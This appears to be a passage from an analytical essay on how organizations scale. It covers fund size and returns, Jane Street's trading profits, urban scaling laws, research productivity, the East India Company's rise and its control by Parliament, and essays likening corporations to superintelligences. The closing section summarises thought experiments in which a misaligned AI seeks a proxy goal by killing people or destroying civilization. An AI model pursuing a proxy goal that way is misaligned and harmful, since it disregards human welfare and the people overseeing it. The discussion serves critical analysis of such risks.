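Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, therefore compared each US mutual fund with itself over time. They found strong evidence that a fund's returns fall as the active fund industry grows. The evidence that returns fall as the fund itself grows was weaker, and not statistically significant after they corrected for bias. They also found that managers had become more skilled, but investors had not benefited because the managers were competing against better rivals in a larger industry.

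*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2015) measures skill by the money a manager takes out of the market, calculated as the fund's return above its benchmark multiplied by its size. By this measure, beating the benchmark by 1 percent with $10 billion shows more skill than beating it by 10 percent with $10 million. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between managers lasted for up to ten years. More than half of funds lost money by this measure, though, so a minority of skilled managers produced the positive average.

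Later researchers disagreed about the effect of a fund's own size. Zhu (2018) modified the method of Pástor and colleagues and found that returns decline significantly as a fund grows. Reuter and Zitzewitz compared funds just above and just below the cutoffs for Morningstar's star ratings. Such funds are almost identical, but the extra star attracts money, so the comparison works rather like an experiment. They found little sign that the additional money hurt returns.

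An older study, *Does Fund Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* (Chen and colleagues, 2004), offers evidence on whether organization or the market causes the decline. Returns fell most with size among funds that invest in small companies, whose shares are hard to buy in quantity without raising the price. Belonging to a larger family of funds did not hurt performance, so a big company could apparently run many funds without lowering their returns. Chen and colleagues suspected that organization also mattered inside each fund, where several managers may have to agree on an investment. All these studies concern mutual funds, which trade slowly compared with Medallion, so they can't show how quickly returns fall as a fast trading firm grows.

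### Jane Street's record profits

Jane Street, a New York firm that trades mostly with its own money, has earned far more than Medallion did in the years Zuckerman covers. Medallion's best full year up to 2018 brought in $8.9 billion before fees. Jane Street's net trading revenue was $10.6 billion in 2023, $20.5 billion in 2024 and, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026), a record $39.6 billion in 2025. It made a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*.

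The most a trading firm can earn in dollars has clearly risen. Part of the reason is that Jane Street is mainly a market maker. It continuously offers to buy and sell, and earns the small gap between its two prices. Other traders pay for this service, so a market maker's income can grow with the amount of trading, while a fund that exploits price errors eventually runs out of errors to exploit. Another reason is that the US stock market more than doubled in value between 2018 and 2025.

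Jane Street's revenue also includes gains on long-term investments, such as its stakes in the AI company Anthropic and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Some of its trading profits are in dispute because India's securities regulator accused it in July 2025 of manipulating a stock index to profit from options. The firm denied this.

Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month*. It had invested in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet on AI companies with borrowed money. The fund's portfolio fell 67 percent that month, and the fund sold most of its shares to the investment firm Citadel after lenders demanded more collateral. Jane Street also lost money on Asian shares unrelated to AI, and its usual hedges failed to protect it. An internal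 memo quoted by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn attributed much of the loss to the same trades that had done well in the second quarter. Unlike LTCM, Jane Street could absorb the loss, and its revenue for the first seven months of the year still exceeded $40 billion.

Much of the money goes to the people who do the thinking. Jane Street paid its staff an average of $2.7 million each in 2025 (McMurray 2026, *Jane Street's UK pay*). A firm that paid much less would risk losing them and what they know. In 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, Millennium, over an options strategy that had earned Jane Street about $1 billion in India in 2023. Jane Street claimed that its profits from the strategy had fallen by half after the traders left. Millennium denied wrongdoing, and the parties later settled.

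### A prize that shrinks when others find it

The Millennium case shows how a trading strategy differs from most things that a company produces. Suppose several firms discover the price error in the linear example, with a at 10 percent and b at 1 percent per billion dollars, and each invests the amount that earns it the most given what the others do. The total profit of n firms is then

(a²/b) × n/(n + 1)²

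One firm makes $250 million. Two firms make $222 million combined, and ten make $83 million combined, or about $8 million each. The total falls because their trading removes the error they are all trying to exploit.

Trading firms may be limited more by the profit available than by their organization. If bureaucracy were the limit, dividing a large firm into several small ones would raise their combined profit, just as division raised the total in the toy economy of Imas and colleagues. But dividing Medallion into two rival funds with the same methods would probably have lowered it. Renaissance also limited the money in its fund, even though more money would not have added layers of management.

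A firm can still grow by finding unrelated price errors. Millennium does this with more than 300 separate teams, each paid largely according to its own profits. Strong bonuses suit traders better than they suit Holmström's salesperson, because profit measures most of what a trader is hired to do, although the bonuses can reward traders for hidden risks until those risks cause losses. Nobody outside these firms knows how many errors remain undiscovered, or whether Renaissance would have found many more with 3,000 researchers instead of 300.

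Prices will always contain some errors. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody could earn anything by gathering it, and people would stop. Traders should therefore keep searching for errors only until the profit they expect from finding them no longer covers the cost of looking. A firm can win a larger share of the profits by hiring smarter people or buying faster computers, but its rivals can do the same, and together they leave less mispricing for anyone to find.

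## Cities and national research workforces

Cities offer evidence on what people gain by working near each other without working for the same organization, since nobody directs a city's economy as a chief executive directs a firm. Two software companies may both do better by being in the same city, where they can hire from a larger pool of programmers and learn from each other. By contrast, two trading firms that discover the same price error reduce each other's profits.

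### How output rises with population

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities in the United States, China and Europe. As far as possible, they treated a city as a whole labour market, including the suburbs people commute from. They estimated β in the formula Y = A·N^β, where N is the city's population.

| | Cities | β | Change per head when population doubles |
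|---|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 331 | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes, US | 287 | 1.16 | +12% |
| GDP, China | 295 | 1.15 | +11% |
| Total wages, US | 361 | 1.12 | +9% |
| Household electricity use, Germany | 377 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Length of electrical cables, Germany | 380 | 0.87 | −9% |
| Road surface, Germany | 29 | 0.83 | −11% |

The things people produce by interacting, including crime, grow faster than a city's population. Household needs grow in proportion to population, and infrastructure grows more slowly because more people share each road and cable.

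A later review, *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), gives about 1.15 as the typical exponent for wages and GDP. At that exponent, doubling a city's population raises output per person by 11 percent, because total output rises by a factor of 2^1.15, or 2.22, and twice as many people share it. Writers often mistakenly give the increase as 15 percent, as *Universities Scale Like Cities* does. People in a city of ten million would each produce about twice as much as people in a city of 100,000.

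### Deriving the exponent from encounters and travel

Bettencourt (2013), in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, tried to explain these exponents with a model of how people move around. Suppose N people live on an area of land L. The number of others that each person meets is proportional to the density, N/L. If encounters are equally valuable on average in every city, each person produces g·N/L, where g combines the value of an encounter with how far people travel. The city's total output is then

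Y = g·N²/L

The next step is to work out how much land the city covers. Bettencourt assumes that residents must be able to afford to reach any part of it, since otherwise it would not be a single city. The cost of crossing a city is proportional to its width, and therefore to √L. The city spreads out until what each person produces just covers this cost:

g·N/L = c·√L

This makes L proportional to N^(2/3), so larger cities are denser. Substituting that into the first formula makes output proportional to N²/N^(2/3), or N^(4/3). Doubling the population would then raise output per head by 26 percent, far more than the data show.

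Bettencourt argues that this version goes wrong because people meet in streets and other public spaces, which cover only part of the land. Suppose each new resident needs a stretch of road about as long as the typical distance between neighbours, √(L/N). The total area of road is then proportional to N·√(L/N), which works out as N^(5/6). Using the road area instead of the land area gives

Y ∝ N²/N^(5/6) = N^(7/6)

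The model therefore predicts exponents of 1.17 for output and 0.83 for roads. For US metropolitan areas in 2006, Bettencourt found 1.13 and 0.85.

This is a good match for a model with so few parts, but the match depends heavily on the exponent for land. If land grew in proportion to population, roads would too, and output per head would not rise. The published land exponents that Bettencourt lists range from 0.56 to 1.04, partly because researchers define cities differently, so they are a weak test of this step.

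### Other curves and other boundaries

The statistician Cosma Shalizi doubted that American cities follow a power law at all. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), he examined the output of 366 metropolitan areas and also found an exponent of 1.12. Population explained 96 percent of the variance in the logarithm of total output, but Shalizi calculated that it would explain 94 percent even if size had no effect on productivity, because a city with ten times as many people would still produce roughly ten times as much.

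When he looked at output per head, the power law explained only 24 percent of the variation between cities. Its typical error was 26 percent, compared with 30 percent for guessing the same figure for every city. A logarithmic curve, which rises more and more slowly, fitted about as well, and so did a logistic curve, which eventually levels off. So we can't tell from these data whether a city much larger than New York would be any more productive than New York.

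Shalizi also controlled for the share of each city's output that came from four industries, including finance and professional services. In the 133 cities with complete figures, the effect of population then disappeared. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, replied that this kind of comparison is redundant because large cities have specialized industries that small ones lack. They have a point, since a surgeon who performs one rare operation needs millions of people nearby to find enough patients. Controlling for specialists therefore removes part of what size contributes. But Shalizi doubted that simply adding people to a city would bring it those industries.

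The exponent can also depend on how a city's boundary is drawn. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, divided England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways, by varying how dense an area had to be and how many of its workers had to commute to the centre. Total income rose roughly in proportion to population whichever definition they used. Patents rose faster than population among all cities with more than 10,000 people, but not clearly so among only those with more than 50,000. Cambridge produced far more patents than expected for its size, while some places with over 180,000 people had none in a decade.

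London did better than the other cities on most measures, and Arcaute and colleagues suggest that its role as a world city may distort the comparison. England and Wales may also have too few large cities to show a clear pattern. Bettencourt and Lobo found in *Urban Scaling in Europe* (2015) that single European countries had too few cities for strong conclusions, but that the expected scaling appeared when they pooled data from several countries.

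Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, tested how much the results depend on statistical assumptions. The usual method gives a village as much weight as a metropolis. Half of Brazil's population lives in the 201 largest of its 5,565 municipalities, so the fitted line mainly describes small municipalities. They applied five statistical models to 15 datasets and found that four quantities rose faster than population, three rose more slowly and four rose in proportion. The results for the other four were inconclusive. For cinema attendance in Europe, the exponent was 1.46 in one model and 1.00 in another.

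The GDP of American cities increased more than proportionally with population in all five models, with exponents between 1.11 and 1.14. The same was true in Brazil and across the richer countries of the OECD. Economic output per person therefore tends to be higher in larger cities, though not in every country, and no single exponent applies everywhere.

### Talented people move to large cities

People in a large city may produce more because the city makes them more productive, or because more productive people choose to live there. *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström, 2019) separated these explanations using Swedish records on 1.29 million employed men in 73 labour markets. The records included education, work experience and results from cognitive tests the men took as conscripts.

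Total wages scaled with city population with an exponent of 1.082, so a doubling of population was associated with 5.8 percent higher wages per head. When Keuschnigg and colleagues compared men with similar education, experience, test scores and types of job, the exponent fell to 1.028. The lower figure may understate the effect of cities, because a large city might have helped some of the men get better jobs or more education.

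Keuschnigg and colleagues also followed men who moved to larger labour markets and compared their wages ten years later with what they would probably have earned at home. This gave an estimate of 0.050, which is probably too high because people who expect to gain the most are the most likely to move. The two estimates imply that 34 to 61 percent of the scaling comes from the city itself, so doubling a city's population would raise wages by about 2 to 3.5 percent.

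Economists had found similar effects elsewhere. In France, Pierre-Philippe Combes, Gilles Duranton and Laurent Gobillon (2008) found that allowing for individual workers' skills roughly halved the effect of density on wages, to an exponent of about 0.03. In Spain, Jorge De la Roca and Diego Puga (2017) found that the exponent relating wages to city size was about 0.02 when workers first moved to a larger city and 0.05 after several years. Workers who moved away again kept part of the gain, which suggests that they had learned something. In the United States, David Card, Jesse Rothstein and Moises Yi (2025) attributed about half of the variation in average wages between local labour markets to differences in workers' ability and half to the places themselves.

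An able programmer who moves from a small town to Stockholm raises Stockholm's average and lowers the town's. The country gains only if she produces more in Stockholm than she would have at home, so these smaller estimates better show how much concentration itself adds.

### What happens when one city grows

Most studies compare many cities in the same year, but readers often want to know what will happen when a particular city grows. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) shows that the comparison and the growth of a single city can give completely different answers. Suppose one city has a million people on 200 square kilometres and another has four million on 400. Comparing them gives an exponent of 0.5 for land, since four times as many people use twice as much. But each city may always have added land in exact proportion to its population,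 which would give an exponent of 1.

Marquis and Barthelemy found much the same pattern in data on 19 cities. Comparisons between the cities gave exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 for land, close to Bettencourt's two thirds, while most individual cities had expanded roughly in proportion to their population. This does not refute his model, which allows cities to spread out as travel gets cheaper, but a mayor can't use the model's exponent to predict how much land the next million residents will need.

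In 363 American metropolitan areas, the exponent relating total wages to population stayed close to 1.13 when cities were compared with each other, but averaged about 4 or 5 when each city was followed over time. The higher figure does not show that growth makes cities much more productive. If a city's population grows by 1 percent a year and its total wages grow by 5 percent, the exponent is about 5, even if most of the increase comes from inflation and new technology that raise wages everywhere.

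### West on companies

The physicist Geoffrey West, one of Bettencourt's co-authors in 2007, thinks companies differ fundamentally from cities. In *Scale* (2017), he used data on nearly 29,000 companies listed in the United States between 1950 and 2009, and reported that measures such as sales and profits rise with the number of employees to a power of about 0.9. With that exponent, a company that doubles its workforce has about 7 percent lower sales and profits per employee. West argues that a growing company becomes dominated by bureaucracy and loses the variety that makes cities inventive.

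His data do not establish this. They combine industries as different as oil and retailing, so the exponent partly depends on which industries have the largest firms. Sales also include the value of what a company buys from others, so a supermarket counts the full price of a tin of soup it did not make. OECD statistics on value added, which exclude such purchases, generally show that larger manufacturing firms produce more per worker than small ones. Small listed companies are also unusual, because most small firms never sell shares to the public.

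West also points out that companies disappear much more often than cities. He and three colleagues reported in *The mortality of companies* (2015) that about half of listed US companies disappear within roughly ten years, whatever their age. However, many disappeared because another company bought them, which cannot happen to a city, and their employees may have carried on with the same work.

Cities and companies can have different exponents even though most people in cities work for companies. A city that doubles in size may have twice as many companies, each about the same size as before. Each company then needs no more internal coordination than before, but has more suppliers, customers and recruits nearby.

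A city also has no common goal. Its residents need to agree on roads, laws and taxes, but a restaurant and a hospital can both do well without agreeing on what the city should achieve. A city therefore avoids most of the coordination that slowed Brooks's programmers, but for the same reason nobody can direct its combined abilities at one problem, as Oppenheimer did when he moved Los Alamos to implosion. Los Angeles has millions of skilled workers, but its mayor can't order film crews to design aircraft. As a result, a rich city has much less power over its rivals than you might expect from its output.

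### More researchers for the same progress

The world's researchers also mostly work without a common employer or goal, but they can use each other's published results wherever they live. If having more researchers made each one more productive, the enormous growth of research since the Second World War should have made progress much faster.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that research productivity had fallen. They measured research effort as research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, and research productivity as the growth rate produced by a given amount of effort. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35 percent a year for decades, doubling roughly every two years. But sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s,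 so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity had declined in medicine and in work on crop yields. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, but productivity growth had not increased.

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. A chip designer today adds far more transistors to each chip than a designer did in 1971, because 35 percent of a billion is more than 35 percent of a thousand. Percentages are a reasonable choice for the economy, since living standards depend on how fast output grows relative to its current level.

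*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), a study of American firms by Teresa Fort and four colleagues, suggests a different reason for the decline. The firms got at least as many patents as before from a given amount of research, and the link between patents and growth stayed fairly stable, but output unrelated to patenting declined. Patents vary greatly in value, so the patent counts don't prove that good ideas are as easy to find as ever. Still, growth may have been disappointing partly for reasons that have little to do with research.

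### Duplicated effort

Two quite different things could reduce the progress per researcher. Researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work, or the remaining discoveries may be harder because earlier researchers have already made the easy ones. A growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995 keeps these apart. If R is the number of researchers and K the stock of knowledge, the new knowledge they produce each year is

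ΔK = d·R^λ·K^φ

where d is a constant. The exponent λ describes duplication, and plays the same part as β does for an organization. If λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the new knowledge. If λ = 0.5, effective research effort rises by a factor of √2, or 41 percent, so each researcher contributes 29 percent less. Two laboratories that find the same gene in the same month have together discovered only one gene.

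The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if existing knowledge makes research easier, as a better microscope does, and negative if earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

Duplication alone can't explain the figures for computer chips. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers provide only 4.2 times as much effective effort, but even that increase didn't speed up growth, so something else must have made each further doubling harder.

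Measuring λ is difficult because researchers and knowledge have increased together. Knowledge grows at a steady rate g only if the extra effort from new researchers exactly offsets the effect of a larger stock of knowledge. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, this requires

g = λn/(1 − φ)

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and knowledge by 1 percent. These rates fit λ = 1 and φ = −3, meaning no duplication but discoveries that rapidly get harder, and they fit λ = 0.5 and φ = −1 equally well. If a government quickly doubled its research workforce, new knowledge would at first arrive twice as fast in the first case but only 41 percent faster in the second. In both cases, the growth rate would later fall back to 1 percent if the workforce then kept growing at 4 percent a year.

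### Small and large research teams

How researchers divide into teams may also affect what they discover. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used an index that compares how later work cites a paper with how it cites the paper's own references:

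D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If ten later works cite only the paper, five cite both, and five cite only its references, D is 0.25. A score near 1 means the paper has replaced the work it drew on, while a score near −1 means readers treat it as a development of that work.

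Papers by small teams tended to have higher scores, and large teams tended to develop recent and already popular ideas. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, so a preference for small teams among more original people doesn't fully explain it. Important papers can also have low scores. A 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter physicists had predicted seventy years earlier, scored −0.58, and the leader of its team later shared a Nobel prize for the work.

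Later researchers found problems with the index. A paper with a longer list of references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them, which lowers its score even if its ideas are just as new. Reference lists and teams have both grown over time. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025) allowed for this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. They found that the effect of team size was very small, and that beyond about eight authors, larger teams had slightly higher scores.

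Even the initial result would not show that splitting a large team into small ones would make its members more original. Scientists choose a team to suit the problem, and some problems need a large one. The detection of gravitational waves in 2015 confirmed a prediction that Einstein had made alone a century earlier, but it required detectors four kilometres long, and the paper reporting it had about a thousand authors.

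## The East India Company

Most companies operate under the laws of a state much stronger than they are. The English East India Company is the clearest exception. It began as a group of London merchants who wanted to buy pepper and other Asian goods, and by the 1850s it ruled or dominated nearly all of India.

### From trading posts to an empire

Queen Elizabeth I granted the Company its charter on 31 December 1600, with a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later charters also let it wage war. For most of the seventeenth century it was poorer than its Dutch rival and traded from coastal settlements with the permission of local rulers. After a hundred years its head office had only 35 permanent employees, according to historian William Dalrymple's *The First Predator* in Open.

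In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it with the help of a Royal Navy squadron, then joined a plot by Bengali bankers and nobles to replace the nawab. At the Battle of Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,100 men, two thirds of them Indian, against some 50,000. But Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, was in the plot and kept his troops out of the fighting. He became nawab and rewarded the Company and its officers, giving Clive £234,000.

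In 1764 the Company won a harder battle at Buxar against an alliance of the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and a deposed nawab of Bengal. The next year the emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two nearby provinces. The Company had been shipping silver from Britain to pay for Indian goods, but it could now use the tax revenue for that and for a larger army.

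The people of Bengal gained little from their new rulers. A famine in 1769–70 killed at least a million of them, and by some estimates ten million. The Company kept collecting taxes, and Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that net revenue in 1771 had been higher than before the famine.

The Company's armies captured Delhi in 1803, defeated the Maratha states of central and western India by 1818 and conquered the Punjab in 1849. History Hit's *20 Facts About The East India Company* puts the army at about 200,000 in 1803 and the population under Company rule at around 60 million. National Geographic puts the army at 260,000 at its height.

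The London office stayed small. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, counts about 150 regular office staff in 1784 and nearly 300 in 1833. But the Company's London warehouses employed more than 3,000 labourers at their peak, according to *The Warehouse Labourers* (2017), and London Lives' *British East India Company* puts the whole home establishment at over 3,670 people in 1801. *The Tigers of Leadenhall Street* gives 30,000 employees in London in 1798, which presumably includes many people the other counts leave out. Whichever figure is right, soldiers, tax collectors and clerks in India did most of the work of ruling the country, as they did under the Indian Civil Service after 1858.

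### Why the Company won

The Company had tried force before, in 1686, against the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India. It lost so badly that it had to ask the emperor for a pardon and pay a fine. After the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, the empire broke up into states that fought each other. A few thousand well-drilled soldiers could then decide a struggle between local rivals, as they did at Plassey.

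Historians disagree about what mattered most after that. In *The Anarchy* (2019), Dalrymple stresses the support of Indian bankers, who lent to the Company and moved its money around India because they expected it to repay them. He has also suggested that the British Parliament's backing was perhaps the most important factor, because it brought ships and soldiers when the Company fought the French. Randolf Cooper argues in *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India* (2003) that better weapons can't explain the Company's victories over the Marathas in 1803, because the Marathas had excellent artillery. The Company had better credit, and it paid many of the Marathas' European officers to leave.

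The economic historian Tirthankar Roy gives more credit to organization. The Company collected taxes centrally and spent them on a permanent army under its own command, while many of its opponents depended on local chiefs who raised their own troops and kept much of the revenue. The Company also had good sources of information. In *Empire and Information* (1996), Christopher Bayly describes how it took over the spies, runners and news-writers that Indian rulers had used. But British officials knew little about village life, and the rebellion of 1857 took them by surprise.

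These causes reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Bengal's taxes made the Company a safe borrower, loans paid its soldiers, and the soldiers conquered more land to tax. Winning one war therefore helped pay for the next, a compounding advantage that studies of ordinary firms have not found. But good organization alone would probably not have been enough, because the Company needed the Mughal Empire to break up first.

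### Employees half a year away

*Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) points out that the Company's employees in Asia were six to eight months' sail from London. Punishing an employee who cheated could take years. The directors also learned about Asian markets mainly from the employees they were trying to supervise, so they could not easily tell bad luck from dishonesty.

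Many employees traded on their own account, buying goods in one Asian port and selling them in another. The Company had withdrawn from this trade by 1680 and left it to individuals. It also gave ships' officers space for private goods when they sailed between Asian ports. It did not allow captains to delay its ships for their own business, but many did.

*Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu 2005) argues that private trade helped the Company control its staff. Like Holmström's salesperson, employees had two tasks, trading for the Company and trading for themselves. Their salaries and the bonds they posted before being hired did little to keep them honest. The threat of dismissal worked better because they would lose the Company resources that their private trade depended on.

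Suppose a merchant earns £20 a year in salary and £500 from private trade, and expects to stay for ten more years. If cheating carries a one-in-five chance of dismissal, his expected loss from it is £1,040, compared with £40 if he had only his salary to lose. *Job design and the benefits of private trade* (Casas-Arce and Hejeebu, 2004) adds that the freedom to trade privately can also keep less able people from applying. The paper uses the same theory to explain how American universities employ professors.

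The threat of dismissal works only if an employee can't gain more by breaking the rules than by keeping the job. A merchant with £1,040 at stake might resist stealing a few bales of cloth, but after Plassey, a senior officer could make more from one change of ruler than from a lifetime of trade.

### How private trade connected Asian ports

Erikson and Bearman used ships' records to reconstruct the routes of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833. Captains did not record their own misconduct, so the researchers inferred it by classifying a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than the average for that season and returned to a port it had already visited. By this test, 288 of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764 were private trade.

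They then removed these voyages to see whether the remaining routes still connected the Company's ports. Their measure of connection is

H = Σ(aᵢ/z)²

where z is the total number of ports and aᵢ is the number in each connected group. If 40 ports form one group, H is 1, and if they split into two groups of 20, it is 0.5. (Further rules for networks with several routes between ports let the score go above 1.) Without the private voyages, the network split into two separate parts in 1712, 1720 and 1728. Removing the same number of other voyages to the same destinations did less damage. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to discover new ports.

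Erikson and Bearman conclude that the captains' misconduct helped make the Company the strongest trading power in Asia by creating a well-connected network, which gave it better information about prices and more sources of supply. The Dutch company tried to keep tighter control by running its trade through a single headquarters in Batavia, now Jakarta. Officials there protected the business they already had and failed to develop direct trade with China.

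Part of the result follows from how Erikson and Bearman identified private trade. A ship that stays longer and doubles back will usually make more trips between ports than one that loads its cargo and goes home, so removing such ships takes away more connections. They also did not measure how much the Company earned from the extra connections. The Company leased its ships and paid fees when they were late, and these may have come to as much as 36 percent of profits in some sailing seasons.

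Private trade could also do great harm to other people. In 1753 Henry Kent, captain of the *Dragon*, spent several months in Madagascar on his way to India and took 74 slaves on board, although the Company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. He then missed the season for sailing home and kept the ship in Asia an extra year at the Company's expense.

### Wars the directors did not want

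Private trade by its employees helped draw the Company into politics. Employees in Bengal used the Company's exemption from internal customs duties for their own goods, which reduced the nawab's revenue and put Indian merchants at a disadvantage. When Mir Qasim, who had replaced Mir Jafar as nawab, tried to end the employees' advantage, the dispute led to a war, which the Company won at Buxar.

The directors often opposed such wars because they were expensive, while officers in India could gain promotion and plunder. Bowen (2009) writes in *People* that those in London could do little to influence expansion or the conduct of the Company's servants. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered large territories and more than doubled the Company's debt in India. The directors wanted him gone, and he was eventually replaced, but the Company kept most of the land.

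Slow paperwork added to the time at sea. Philips reports that after 1784, the Company's office rarely took less than six months to draft a reply to a letter from India, and the government usually kept the draft for another three or four. With six months at sea each way, an official in Calcutta would wait at least 21 months for an answer. The correspondence grew from 4,688 pages in 1793 to 11,218 in 1812, and by 1807 the office was two years behind.

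Directors joined the committee that revised the Company's replies to India by seniority, after an average of twelve years on lesser committees, so those who had worked in India often had outdated knowledge. In 1829 the directors admitted that, except on general policy and personal cases, their instructions rarely reached India in time, but they thought their comments on past decisions could still guide future ones. The head office therefore reviewed decisions more than it directed them, and the Company's strength in war owed little to quick decisions made in London.

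### How Parliament took control

The Company and the British state depended on each other. Parliament could end the Company's monopoly, but ministers wanted its loans and taxes. According to *Company-state at home*, the state also relied on the Company's staff to collect customs on Asian goods because it lacked the administrative capacity to do so itself.

The Company's financial trouble gave Parliament a chance to intervene. Shareholders had expected Bengal to make them rich and pushed the dividend up to 12.5 percent, but military spending, the famine and a banking crisis in 1772 left the Company short of cash. In 1773 the government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act. The Act created a governor-general with a council of four, and required the directors to show ministers their letters from India about political, military and financial matters. Philips calls the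 Act an almost complete failure. Three of the four councillors outvoted Hastings, the first governor-general, for about two years.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further and put a government Board of Control over the Company's political decisions. It also declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes, but Wellesley later pursued it anyway. The directors kept the right to fill most jobs in India, because Pitt did not want ministers to use those jobs to buy support. Each director's salary was only £300 a year, but Philips estimates that the jobs each director could give away would have sold for £5,000 to £6,000.

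Between 1784 and 1833, 45 of the Company's 110 directors sat in Parliament, and 60 to 100 members usually owned its stock. Parliament nevertheless opened trade with India to other British merchants in 1813, and in 1833 it ended the Company's monopoly on trade with China. That monopoly was the last of the privileges that, by Bowen's account, had been eroding since 1760. *Comparative Advantage and Colonial Monopoly* (Galiani, Lopez Cruz and colleagues, 2026) models why such monopolies end. In the model, a colonial monopoly changes prices in ways that help some groups at home and hurt others, so its survival depends on which groups can form a political coalition.

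After 1833 the Company governed India on the Crown's behalf but no longer traded. In 1857 much of its Bengal army rebelled, and British troops and loyal Indian soldiers took more than a year to defeat the uprising. Early in 1858 the Company petitioned Parliament against a government plan to end Company rule. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of its senior officials, drafted the petition. Parliament still transferred the Company's territories and powers to the Crown that August.

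The Company never used its army to resist Parliament, and would have had little chance if it had tried. Its shareholders and directors lived in Britain, its officers had families and property there, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea between Britain and India.

### A chartered monopoly with an army

The Company shows that a corporation can take over a country. Its Dutch counterpart ruled much of Java until the Dutch state took over its possessions at the end of the eighteenth century. Both companies conquered people abroad but lost their power to the governments that had chartered them.

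The East India Company's conquests are weaker evidence about what a modern firm could do, because they depended on raising an army and taxing a population, which a firm today can't legally do. The Company's head office was also small and slow, so its success is little evidence of how much power a company could gain by employing more or better minds. Its history also can't show whether a company whose owners and staff had no ties to its home country would submit to that country's government, or whether it could defend itself without that government's help.

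## The argument that corporations are already superintelligences

Some writers argue that even ordinary corporations are already superintelligences, meaning systems far more capable than any person, and that their goals conflict with human welfare. Some of these writers conclude that the danger people fear from AI is already here. Others point out that corporations have not destroyed humanity, and conclude that superhuman AI might not either.

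### Corporations as the real danger

People who worry about AI often imagine a machine whose goal is close, but not identical, to what humans want. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 essay on the blog Quiet Babylon, discusses a machine that wants people to press a button whenever it answers a question correctly. Once it is powerful enough, it kills them all and has the button pressed automatically. The essay compares this machine to a market of profit-maximizing firms. For a long time, firms made money mainly by selling people better products, so profit and human welfare rose together. The essay suggests that firms then became powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves, for example by influencing politics. By its own account, the essay was written hastily and needs many caveats.

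In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that destroys civilization to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine would never ask whether its plan was a good idea, but then he decided that corporations behave the same way. Their managers can ask the question, but markets don't reward them for it. He worried more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a future machine.

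Another novelist, Charles Stross (2017), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Every company needs revenue to survive, so it has a reason to bend laws in its favour. His example was the car industry and its allies in oil and road building, whose products were involved in about 1.25 million deaths a year. He credited regulation with making cars much safer, but thought it often fails because regulators come from the industries they regulate, or because the law is too slow. For instance, the European Union's rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people.

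These arguments don't really depend on corporations being superintelligent, since a firm can do great harm just by being rich and badly supervised. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", also describes corporations as AIs but concedes that they are badly designed, because they pass information up their hierarchies poorly.

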